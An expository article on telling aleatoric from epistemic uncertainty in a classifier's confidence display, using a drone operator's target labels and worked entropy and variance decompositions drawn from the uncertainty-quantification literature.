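# Separating Epistemic from Aleatoric Uncertainty in What an Autonomous Agent Displays

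## Two kinds of uncertainty and the operator who must act on them

An image classifier usually attaches a probability to the label it chooses, and the operator usually sees that probability as a percentage, called the confidence score. The score can be low for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training examples of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces *aleatoric* to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and *epistemic* to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

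*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used survey, illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with everyday examples. Before a coin toss, even someone with a perfect model of the coin can give only fifty-fifty odds. A person who speaks no Swahili would also give fifty-fifty odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find the answer in a dictionary (it means head). The probabilities are the same in both cases, but looking something up helps only in the second.

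Suppose a reconnaissance drone flies over a road and a box labelled "military vehicle, 60%" appears on its operator's screen. The operator can accept the label, order the drone to take another look, or pass the image to an analyst. Armed forces have used similar systems for years. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes the first product of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to imagery, as an algorithm that recognised objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. The US Army has since tested its own target-recognition software for drones with an operational unit, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*.

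### From the camera to the screen

The 60% is computed from light or heat that travels from the vehicle to a sensor. Distance, haze, motion and camouflage netting all reduce the detail the image records, and at some point a military truck and a civilian lorry produce nearly the same patch of pixels. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because training the classifier on thousands more such patches would not separate the two. Night flights make it worse in one respect. In RBC-Ukraine's *Розробник БпЛА пояснив, як машинний зір знижує навантаження на операторів розвіддронів*, a project manager at the drone maker TAF Industries said that crews flying at night rely entirely on thermal cameras, which show far less visual detail, although a running engine stands out sharply against cold ground. An object in a thermal image can therefore be easy to find but harder to identify.

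Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, arises before the drone takes off, while engineers fit the classifier to labelled images. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide it into two kinds. The engineers may have chosen a type of model that cannot express the true relation between images and labels, however much data they give it. Or the type may be adequate, but the fitted model may still fall short of the best model of that type because the data were too few or too poor.

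A sensor example of epistemic uncertainty comes from Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, who describe a camera in a forward position that feeds a neural network, which in turn labels enemy vehicles for an analyst. The enemy brings in a new camouflage pattern. The image can be perfectly sharp and the classifier still has nothing to go on, because no vehicle in its training images wore that pattern. (The scenario is invented, and they call it somewhat contrived themselves. They also count a noisy image as an epistemic case, on the ground that it looks unlike the training images, so the border between the two kinds is less firm than the examples suggest.)

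When the drone's image arrives, the classifier gives each possible label a score, and the scores add up to one. It might give "military vehicle" 0.60, "civilian lorry" 0.35 and everything else 0.05. An ordinary classifier computes these scores from a single set of fitted parameters, as though no other set could have fitted the training images equally well, and it does not record how many of those images resembled the new one. The screen then shows only the top label and its score, which discards information but adds no uncertainty about the vehicle. The operator sees 60% and cannot tell whether the classifier is unsure because haze obscured the vehicle or because the paint scheme is new to it.

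### Why the operator should care which kind it is

There is a good argument that the operator should not care which kind of uncertainty is involved. A US National Academies panel reviewing guidelines for estimating earthquake hazard illustrated it with a coin flip in *Treatment of Uncertainty*. All the uncertainty about the outcome is aleatoric before the flip and epistemic afterward, while a hand still covers the coin, but a rational person would bet the same way both times. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone forced to decide on the spot. If the drone operator could only accept or reject a label given with 60% confidence, the right choice would be the same for either kind of uncertainty, provided the 60% was sound.

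The argument no longer applies when the operator can delay the decision and gather more information, as this one can. Two of the three options, another pass and an analyst's review, provide different kinds of information. If haze caused the 60% score, a lower pass or a new angle can supply the missing detail, while an analyst would see the same hazy frame. If the cause is a camouflage pattern missing from the training data, a second pass gives the classifier a sharper image of a pattern it still has no examples of, so the score may rise without becoming more reliable. An analyst may do better in that case because she can draw on knowledge that was not in the training images. In the scenario of Tomsett and colleagues, she knows that the enemy paints different kinds of vehicle in the same patterns, so she distrusts a label once she sees that it is based on the paint.

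The causes of uncertainty and the operator's options match only loosely. The TAF manager told RBC-Ukraine that analysts at Ukrainian command posts rewatch the video and compare it with other intelligence, which can help with a blurred image too. An official at the US agency for imagery intelligence told Defense One (2025) that his profession always looks for corroboration before it declares a positive identification, whatever the source of the doubt. Retraining the model is a slower remedy and suits only epistemic uncertainty. The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* describes a British Army trial with replica mines and other munitions, in which the team showed that it could quickly retrain its models to recognise new types of threat. Retraining helps on later flights, but not with the image an operator has on the screen now.

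### Where the distinction comes from

Both ideas are about as old as the mathematics of probability, which Hacking (2006), in *Duality*, dates to the decade around 1660. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, find both in the work of Blaise Pascal. He and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, whose outcome would vary if it were played repeatedly. Soon afterwards, he treated belief in God as a wager on a fact that is either true or false. Two schools of statistics grew from these ideas. Frequentists take a probability to be a long-run frequency, and Bayesians take it to be a degree of belief.

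Engineers later applied the distinction to risk assessment. The 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for nuclear waste, separated the disruptions that might occur at the site over a regulatory period of 10,000 years from the analysts' uncertainty about many of the inputs to their own calculation (Helton, Martell and Tierney, 2000, *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*). The two kinds of uncertainty are often nested. Wind on a building is random, for example, but engineers learn its statistics from limited records, so their description of the randomness can itself be improved (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026, *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*).

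Doubts about the distinction arose in the same field. The National Academies panel pointed out that replacing a model of randomly scattered earthquakes with one that has faults in uncertain places can leave the total uncertainty roughly unchanged while shifting much of it from aleatory to epistemic. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) took a pragmatic approach, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory otherwise. By this definition, the label depends on both the model and its user, so a different model can change it.

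Machine learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces their adoption through a 2014 paper by Senge and colleagues to Yarin Gal's 2016 thesis and a 2017 computer vision paper by Gal and Alex Kendall. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the 2014 work as tested on medical decisions. Safety was one of the motives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite an analysis that attributed the first fatal crash of a self-driving car, after 130 million miles of testing, to extremely rare circumstances and concluded that such systems need to account for epistemic uncertainty.

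The meaning of epistemic uncertainty narrowed as the term moved from risk engineering to deep learning. For risk engineers, missing knowledge could include expert judgement, unmeasured variables and the right form of the model. Deep learning researchers mostly assume that a large neural network can represent the true relationship, so only the fitted parameters are uncertain and more training data would resolve the uncertainty. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, describes this as the usual sense. Gruber and colleagues object that it assumes the inputs contain every relevant feature, measured without error. This assumption fails for a drone's camera, which can miss relevant features or measure them with error.

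### Calibrated on average, wrong for the new vehicle

A classifier's scores are calibrated when they match how often its labels are right. Of all the images it labels with a score of 60%, about 60 in every 100 should have the right label. Engineers can check this on labeled images that they kept out of training. Without calibration, the percentage has no fixed meaning. But calibration is a property of a large group of images, so it doesn't establish whether the label on the operator's one image is right.

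Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 images a score of 60% and labels 600 of them correctly. In 950 of the images, the vehicle is of a familiar type, and the classifier labels 590 of these correctly, about 62%. The other 50 show a type that was missing from the training images, and it labels 10 of these correctly. The score is exactly calibrated over all 1,000 images but three times too high for the 50 unfamiliar ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case and learns little from its average reliability. Statisticians therefore distinguish a guarantee that holds on average across all inputs from the much stronger guarantee that holds for each input.

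Maven's overall accuracy hides much worse performance in some conditions. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, against 84% for human analysts, but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The Air Force Times article does not report the confidence that the system displayed. If it had displayed 60% in all weather, that figure would have matched its overall accuracy but been at least twice its accuracy in bad weather.

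In the invented example, the check at least included the fifty strange vehicles. The literature calls an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution. Engineers normally take the images for checking from the same collection as the training images, so a vehicle that first appears after deployment is in neither set. Gruber and colleagues warn that calibrated predictions need extreme care when the process that produces the data changes between training and use, and Tomsett and colleagues expect such changes in military operations, where adversaries adapt and the setting shifts.

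An unfamiliar input does not always lower the score, either. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports a test that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program had received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time, with a stated confidence of 90%. This is one general's spoken account, with no published data behind it, but similar errors occur in the laboratory. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that a well-known image classifier wrongly labelled as a typewriter keyboard and a stone wall, with scores of 83% and 88%. The operator therefore has reason to worry about epistemic uncertainty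 when the score is 90% as well as when it is 60%.

To detect ignorance, engineers need something besides the score. One common device is an ensemble, several models trained for the same task, whose disagreement they read as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that five models examine the drone's image. If each of them gives "military vehicle" about 60%, they agree that the image is ambiguous. If they give 95, 90, 85, 20 and 10%, the average is again 60%, but now the answer depends on which model the engineers happened to train, a sign that the training images did not settle the question. (Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since models that learned from the same images can share a blind spot.)

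A spread of plausible predictions for one input is a second-order distribution, meaning a set of probabilities for a probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as her best estimate but be unsure of it because she has little data. A narrow spread around a middling value points to aleatoric uncertainty, and a wide spread points to epistemic uncertainty. Formulas can turn the spread into a separate number for each kind of uncertainty, but they rest on further assumptions.

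### Three questions for the designer

Anyone who designs or evaluates the drone operator's display needs to know whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be defined for this particular system. The distinction between an "ambiguous image" (aleatoric) and an "unknown vehicle" (epistemic) depends on what the designer holds fixed, such as the number of cameras, because a second camera could resolve the ambiguity.

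The two kinds of uncertainty may be hard to measure even once they are defined. Tomsett and colleagues thought it hard even to say what a valid estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be, because when this uncertainty is high, the estimate depends largely on assumptions the engineers made before seeing any data.

Showing the operator both kinds of uncertainty helps only if people under time pressure read the two signals correctly and choose differently because of them. As of 2020 there was little evidence on whether they do. Tomsett and colleagues cite a survey of research on communicating uncertainty that had found no systematic study of how epistemic uncertainty affects decisions.

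## What a single confidence number hides

Suppose the drone runs an ensemble of five models, and each splits its probability between two labels, "military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle". The screen shows the average of the five probabilities for "military vehicle". Three objects come into view.

Detection A is a vehicle in haze, and all five models give 0.60. Detection B is a sharp image of a vehicle in an unusual paint scheme. Three models give 0.99, and the other two give 0.02 and 0.01. Detection C is a tracked excavator, a type of civilian machine that appears in none of the training images, and all five models give 0.97. The operator sees 60%, 60% and 97%. Nothing on the screen distinguishes A from B, and the excavator looks like the most reliable identification of the flight.

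### Dividing the uncertainty with entropy

Averaging discards the spread among the five probabilities, which is what separates A from B. Engineers usually recover it with entropy, a measure of how undecided a set of probabilities is. For two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at ln 2, about 0.693 nats, when p is 0.5. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, set out the standard decomposition for a finite ensemble:

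- total uncertainty = the entropy of the average prediction
- aleatoric uncertainty = the average of the members' own entropies
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

A and B have the same average prediction, 0.60, so they have the same total uncertainty, H(0.60) = 0.673 nats. In A, every member also has an entropy of 0.673, so the epistemic part is zero. In B, each member's prediction is close to 0 or 1. A probability of 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056, and 0.02 has 0.098, so the average entropy is (4 × 0.056 + 0.098) / 5 = 0.064. The remaining 0.609 is epistemic.

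| Detection | Members' probabilities of "military vehicle" | Displayed | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, vehicle in haze | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| B, unusual paint | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.02, 0.01 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.064 | 0.609 |
| C, excavator | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 97% | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |

Christensen and colleagues point out that the result of this subtraction equals the mutual information between the choice of model and the predicted label. This is how much doubt disappears, on average, when someone learns which of the five models made the prediction. Learning this removes nearly all of the doubt in B but none in A, where the models are interchangeable.

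The formula uses only the five probabilities, so its "aleatoric" term measures the doubt that the members share, whatever its cause. In A, the example stipulates that haze caused it. Five models trained on too few civilian lorries could also all output 0.60, and the formula would still return 0.673 aleatoric and 0 epistemic.

### The same contrast in satellite images

Pairs like A and B occur in real imagery. Huang and Mayer (2026), in *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, studied a detector that names aircraft types in satellite images. They made 16 variants of its final layer and applied the entropy decomposition to pairs of types that the detector confuses. They measured ambiguity in the input separately, as the overlap between the two types' body lengths and wingspans on a scale from 0 to 1.

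The Airbus A330 and the Boeing 787 are almost the same size, with an overlap of 0.945, and the variants hardly disagreed about them (0.047 nats of epistemic uncertainty). The Airbus A220 and A350 have almost no overlap in size, yet the variants disagreed strongly about them (0.387 nats out of a possible 0.693). A table of the detector's errors would list both pairs as confusions. Huang and Mayer conclude that more images will not separate the A330 from the 787 by size, although other visual cues might, whereas more training examples of the A220 and A350 should help.

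Their data also contain a case similar to detection C. The ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet, had the fewest training examples of any type, and the detector never chose that label in the test images. The detector clearly had too little training data on this type, but the epistemic estimate was only 0.084 nats for the one pair in which the ARJ21 was a contender. The estimate was low because the variants agreed, with nearly all of them ranking another label above the ARJ21.

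### Agreement on a wrong answer

Showing the two kinds of uncertainty separately solves the problem of A and B, but it makes the display no safer for C, the excavator. The five models share a blind spot, so the epistemic part is zero. C's total uncertainty is also the lowest of the three, so the display would present it as clear and familiar.

The operator also has less reason to check C than the other two. A score of 60% is a reason to look again, whatever the cause, but a score of 97% is not, and an epistemic reading of zero next to it might even discourage her from checking.

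### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common kind of neural network classifier becomes more sure as its inputs become stranger, the opposite of what one might expect. Its basic unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw score for each label is a straight-line function of the input.

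If all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing factor, the input eventually stays in one region, because the regions are finite in number and have no inward dents. From there on, each label's raw score changes at a constant rate, and the label with the highest rate pulls steadily ahead. The last step of the network, the softmax, converts raw scores into probabilities using only the gaps between them. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. Provided that no two labels have exactly the same slopes in the region, the confidence approaches 100% for almost every starting input, even though the network never measures how far the input is from the nearest training image.

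Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only delays the effect. Not all classifiers behave this way, though. Hein and colleagues also showed that an older design, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all labels when it is far from them. Later papers that try to fix ReLU networks themselves include *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023).

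The theorem doesn't strictly cover photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot move infinitely far from the training data, so the evidence for photographs has to come from experiments. Hein and colleagues trained a network on small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95% on new pictures of the same kinds, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed random noise. No label was correct for the house numbers or the noise. Confidence did drop on them, but an operator who saw 80% would be unlikely to conclude that every label was wrong.

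The excavator is closer to what the classifier was trained on, and a simpler explanation may be enough for it. Training rewards a classifier for separating its labels by any cue that works. If every tracked vehicle in the training images was military, the classifier treats tracks as evidence for "military vehicle", and an excavator provides plenty of that evidence. The cue can also be in the background. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in two simple scenes and tested them in three cluttered ones. Networks given the whole image identified 22.8% of the vehicles, while networks given only the vehicle, with the surroundings blacked out, identified 30.8%. Background cues that had helped in the training scenes misled the networks in the new ones.

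### Radar tests with types the model never learned

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) measured how well a classifier's confidence reveals a ship type that was missing from its training. They used satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels from two public collections, one with a resolution of about 1.5 metres and the other about 20 metres. For each collection, they removed one type from training, fitted a small classifier to the other two using each of six large pretrained image models as the base, and tested it on all three types.

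Their measure, the AUROC, is how often a randomly chosen ship of the unknown type receives higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ship of a known type. Chance is 50%, and anything lower means that the unknown ships tend to look more certain than the known ones. Each figure below comes from whichever of the six base models did best on that score.

| Collection and unknown type | Low confidence | Disagreement | Distance from known types |
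|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m, cargo | 62.9% | 51.7% | 59.6% |
| 1.5 m, fishing | 42.1% | 49.0% | 66.3% |
| 1.5 m, tanker | 42.5% | 50.2% | 87.9% |
| 20 m, cargo | 45.8% | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| 20 m, fishing | 75.0% | 52.0% | 82.9% |
| 20 m, tanker | 58.4% | 51.5% | 48.0% |

In three of the six cases, even the best confidence score did worse than chance at separating unknown ships from known ones. High accuracy on known types did not prevent this. The model behind the 42.1% result for fishing vessels was 97.7% accurate on the cargo ships and tankers it was trained on.

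The "disagreement" column comes from ten passes through one classifier with random units switched off, which approximates an ensemble with less compute. It stayed near chance throughout. Awais and colleagues say this is expected when units are switched off only in the small final classifier, so the result is weak evidence about how five separately trained models would perform. They also report rankings rather than average confidence, so we can't tell what percentage an operator would have seen.

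Shaya ran a test closer to the drone's task. The network was trained on images of all 40 vehicle types at a shallow angle of 15°, but of only 30 types at a steep 60°. Tested at 60°, it was right 68.6% of the time on those 30 types, so it would have seemed reasonably competent. On the other ten types it was right 9.0% of the time, and it gave 89.5% of their images the name of one of the 30. With no 60° training images of any type, accuracy was 22.4%, so training on the partial set made the network worse at the types missing from it. Shaya calls these errors confident but publishes no confidence scores, so we don't know what percentages the network assigned to the wrong names.

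In a camera-based test, the ordinary confidence score left no usable threshold. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares ways to flag road obstacles of kinds absent from training. Two standard networks used the top label's score as their confidence. With only three labels to choose from, they needed a threshold of 1.0 to reach a true-positive rate of 95%, which left no room for adjustment. A third method computed its confidence from cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction). It reached the same rate at a threshold of 0.72 and had a wide usable range.

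The last column of the ship table gives a different kind of signal, which measures how far an image lies from the average training image of each known type in the network's internal representation. For tankers, it reached 87.9% in the sharper collection but was no better than chance in the coarser one. Awais and colleagues also found it much less useful for spotting ordinary errors among known types. Distance also gives false alarms. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained vehicle classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy added noise. In the four classifiers they examined closely, a distance test flagged 48 to 92% of the clean simulated images as outliers, yet accuracy on those images stayed high. The test flagged only 16 to 32% of real radar images of the same vehicles, but the classifiers made more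 errors on them, so an operator relying on the test would have distrusted the wrong set.

### The same split for a measured quantity

The drone may also display numbers such as the range to the vehicle, for which variance is a more natural measure than entropy. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) applies a variance split to class probabilities, where a member that gives probability p has variance p(1 − p). Written as total = aleatoric + epistemic, the split is 0.240 = 0.240 + 0 for A, 0.240 = 0.012 + 0.228 for B, and 0.029 = 0.029 + 0 for C. Entropy shows the same pattern.

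For range, each model must output a best estimate (its mean) and a variance around it. If every member counts equally, the rule is

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

In an ensemble, the average of the members' variances is the aleatoric part of the total variance, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. This follows because variance equals the average square minus the square of the average. A member with mean μ and variance σ² has an average square of σ² + μ². Averaging this over the members and subtracting the square of their overall mean leaves the average σ² plus the variance of the μ values.

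Suppose all five models estimate a vehicle's range as 800 m with a standard deviation of 50 m. The total variance is 2,500 + 0 = 2,500 m², and the screen shows 800 ± 50 m. For another vehicle, three models give 840 m and two give 740 m, each with a standard deviation of only 10 m. The mean is again 800 m, the variance is 100 + 2,400 = 2,500 m², and the screen again shows 800 ± 50 m. In the second case every model gives 800 m a very low probability, so it would be more useful to show the operator the two candidate ranges.

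The problem in detection C can also affect range estimates. Suppose the models learned to judge distance by apparent size from full-size vehicles only, and the object is a half-size decoy 400 m away. All five would place it near 800 m. If each reported a standard deviation of 10 m, the screen would show 800 ± 10 m and almost no epistemic uncertainty, even though the estimate was off by 400 m.

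## Deciding what counts as noise and what counts as ignorance

A drone's thermal camera records a vehicle as a warm smear about ten pixels long. If the drone has no other sensor and cannot turn back, nobody can recover the missing detail. If it can fly lower, or also carries a radar, the detail can be recovered, though this uses some fuel. The pixels are identical in both cases, but whether the detail can be recovered depends on what the designers decided before the flight about which sensors to carry and which manoeuvres to allow.

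More thermal training images of the same kind would not sharpen the smear for either drone, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for a classifier that has to label this one image. The drone with the radar can still reduce it, so it is not "irreducible", a stronger term that textbooks often apply to aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, makes the general point that designers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by reformulating the problem, for example by measuring additional features.

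The label can also change during a single flight. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) applies an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen to a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. Uncertainty about the answer counts as epistemic while the chatbot can still ask, and as aleatoric once it stops. If it then finds another question, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again. Similarly, uncertainty from the blur is epistemic while the drone has enough fuel to make another pass, and becomes aleatoric when it has to return.

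### More sensors or more examples

Adding a sensor can reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two classes that overlap when plotted by one feature and separate when plotted by two. Epistemic uncertainty rises because the larger space has more empty regions. Suppose engineers have 1,000 training images and divide each feature into ten intervals. With one feature, each interval holds 100 images on average. With two features, there are 100 cells with an average of ten images each, and with three, there are 1,000 cells with an average of one. A new radar may therefore make a drone's inputs less ambiguous but leave its classifier with very few similar training examples.

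Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, built an algorithm that chooses between the two remedies. It starts with the cheapest type of data about an object and computes a set of candidate labels. The set contains the right label at a rate that the user picks, such as 90%, averaged over all objects. If only one label is in the set, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it compares the two uncertainty estimates:

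- If the epistemic estimate is at least as large as the aleatoric one, it obtains labels for more training examples that resemble the object, and retrains the model.
- If the aleatoric estimate is larger, it acquires the next, more expensive type of data about the object itself.

The loop ends when one label remains. If there are no more types of data to acquire before then, it ends without a prediction. Hoarau and colleagues tried the algorithm on hospital records, where the types of data were the patient's medical record, laboratory tests and microbiological cultures. As they expected, the algorithm rejected fewer predictions for epistemic reasons when the training set was larger. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and it assumes that the two estimates share a scale and matter equally.

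For a drone in flight, the first of these remedies comes too late, so an analyst has to stand in for it.

### Why the label matters for a convoy

In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the distinction does matter. One reason they give is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and analysts who misclassify the uncertainty may overlook this dependence.

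Suppose a convoy of ten similar vehicles crosses the drone's view, and each label has a 40% chance of being wrong. If the errors come from random noise that is independent between images, all ten labels will be wrong about once in 10,000 convoys (0.4 to the tenth power). If the vehicles are all of one unfamiliar type and the classifier treats them alike, the labels are right or wrong together, and all ten are wrong 40% of the time. An operator will probably take ten matching labels as strong confirmation, which is reasonable if the errors come from independent noise but not if they come from a shared gap in training.

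### Definitions that contradict one another

Researchers mostly agree about the thermal smear, but their formal definitions diverge on harder cases. Kirchhof and colleagues list nine schools of thought and show a conflict with a small example. Suppose training has left only two plausible models for some vehicle, one that gives "military" a probability of 1 and one that gives it 0. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is maximal, because the two predictions are opposite. If it depends on how many models remain plausible, it is close to zero, because training has eliminated all but two. A third definition uses the density of training data near the input, so applying it requires knowing how many similar vehicles were in the training set.

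Researchers also disagree about whether errors that come from too simple a model count as aleatoric. Suppose short and long vehicles in some region are all military, medium ones are all civilian, and each group makes up a third of the traffic. A classifier that uses a single cut-off on length can be right at most two-thirds of the time, even with unlimited training images. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever error the best model of the chosen type would still make, so they count the remaining third as aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic because choosing a stronger type of model can also reduce uncertainty. Here, a classifier with two cut-offs would make no errors. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes more generally that a richer model, which tracks more hidden variables, can explain variation that another model leaves as noise.

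The second reading is more useful to a designer, because calling the error aleatoric would suggest buying a sensor when changing the software would be enough.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that even a cleanly defined case can fall outside both categories as people usually describe them. It constructs an uncertainty that is not aleatoric and that no amount of data from ordinary use would reduce, but that one observation of a different kind would remove. A real case might be a new type of truck whose owner is either the army or a haulage firm, the same for every truck, with nothing in the drone's footage to indicate which. A million more frames would leave the odds at fifty-fifty, but one registration document would identify the owner of them all.

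So no classification can satisfy two popular definitions of epistemic uncertainty at once. The trucks' entire 0.693 nats are epistemic if the term means the mutual information from the entropy formula, but none are if it means the part that disappears with more training data. Calling uncertainty "reducible" therefore requires stating what kind of data the system can collect.

### Two words for too many quantities

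In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from having only two terms. Researchers use "aleatoric" for at least four quantities that can differ. On the drone project these would be the randomness in the process that produced the training images, the randomness in the reference labels that engineers use for testing, the average predictive uncertainty of the current models, and the predictive uncertainty that would remain after training on unlimited further data. "Epistemic" covers at least three, including uncertainty about the model's parameters and the drop in predictive uncertainty that unlimited data would bring. Large uncertainty about parameters need not matter to the operator, because very different parameters can produce the same prediction.

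On this view, the entropy formula's "aleatoric" term only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and its "epistemic" term estimates the uncertainty that such data would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues checked this with models simple enough to update exactly and found that the estimates could be far off when data were scarce, which is when a designer would most like to trust the epistemic term. The models had to simulate their own future data and had learned too little to do it well.

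### What mutual information gets wrong about ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, listed properties that any sensible measure should have and checked the entropy formula against them. The formula has some of the basic properties but lacks others. For example, none of its terms is ever negative, and the epistemic part is zero when the classifier has settled on a single prediction.

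Mutual information does not give its highest epistemic reading for complete ignorance, as it should. Suppose a classifier has learned nothing about a vehicle and treats every probability of "military" from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Its total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, of which 0.5 is aleatoric (the average entropy) and only 0.193 is epistemic (the mutual information). An ensemble split evenly between 0 and 1 gets the maximum epistemic value of 0.693, although it excludes every probability in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. If engineers used these numbers in the algorithm of Hoarau and colleagues, the first classifier's larger aleatoric estimate would lead the algorithm to acquire another type of data when the classifier needed training examples.

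The epistemic reading can change when all the predictions shift by the same amount. If two models give 0.4 and 0.6, the epistemic part is 0.020 nats. If they give 0.8 and 1.0, it is 0.075 nats, nearly four times as large. Whether this is a fault is debatable. The models disagree by the same amount in both cases, which suggests the reading should stay the same. But the gap between 0.8 and 1.0 is the difference between one error in five and none, and for many decisions that matters more than an equal gap in the middle of the scale.

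Wimmer and colleagues also want total uncertainty to rise when the predictions spread out around an unchanged average. It doesn't, as detections A and B show by having the same total. They acknowledge that this too can be defended, because the label itself is equally uncertain in both cases.

The paper also mistakenly claims that mutual information can fail this spreading test. Entropy is strictly concave, so spreading the predictions around a fixed average always lowers their average entropy and raises the epistemic part. The paper's example doesn't test this property because it compares two distributions with different averages, 0.70 and 0.50.

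A more serious objection is to the assumption that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to the total. Suppose two vehicle types are truly indistinguishable to the camera, so that the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Before training, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If both are on the same scale and the parts must add up, the aleatoric part has to be zero, which is the largest possible error. Wimmer and colleagues suggest treating the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty as, at best, a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

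Their experiments support this. They trained two kinds of classifier on two standard image collections, using from 1% to 100% of the training images. In three of the four combinations, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as they added training images, even though the test images were no clearer. A classifier with too little training data also estimates the noise in its inputs poorly, which is one reason the epistemic and aleatoric estimates often rise and fall together in practice.

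### Better mathematics, or a measure for each task

Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction as meaningful and indispensable. According to the summary of their position by Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, the problems come from the limits of current mathematical frameworks. Wimmer and colleagues themselves note that a single probability distribution may be unable to separate knowing nothing from knowing that all outcomes are equally likely, and they mention sets of probabilities as an alternative. With such sets, a display could give the range 0 to 1 for a vehicle about which the classifier has no information, and exactly 0.5 for a pair of known lookalikes.

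This is a good answer to the failed properties, because a flaw in mutual information is not a flaw in the idea it is meant to measure. It helps less with the dispute about simple models. A better formula would not settle whether the errors of the single cut-off count as noise, because that depends on whether the designer is willing to change the model.

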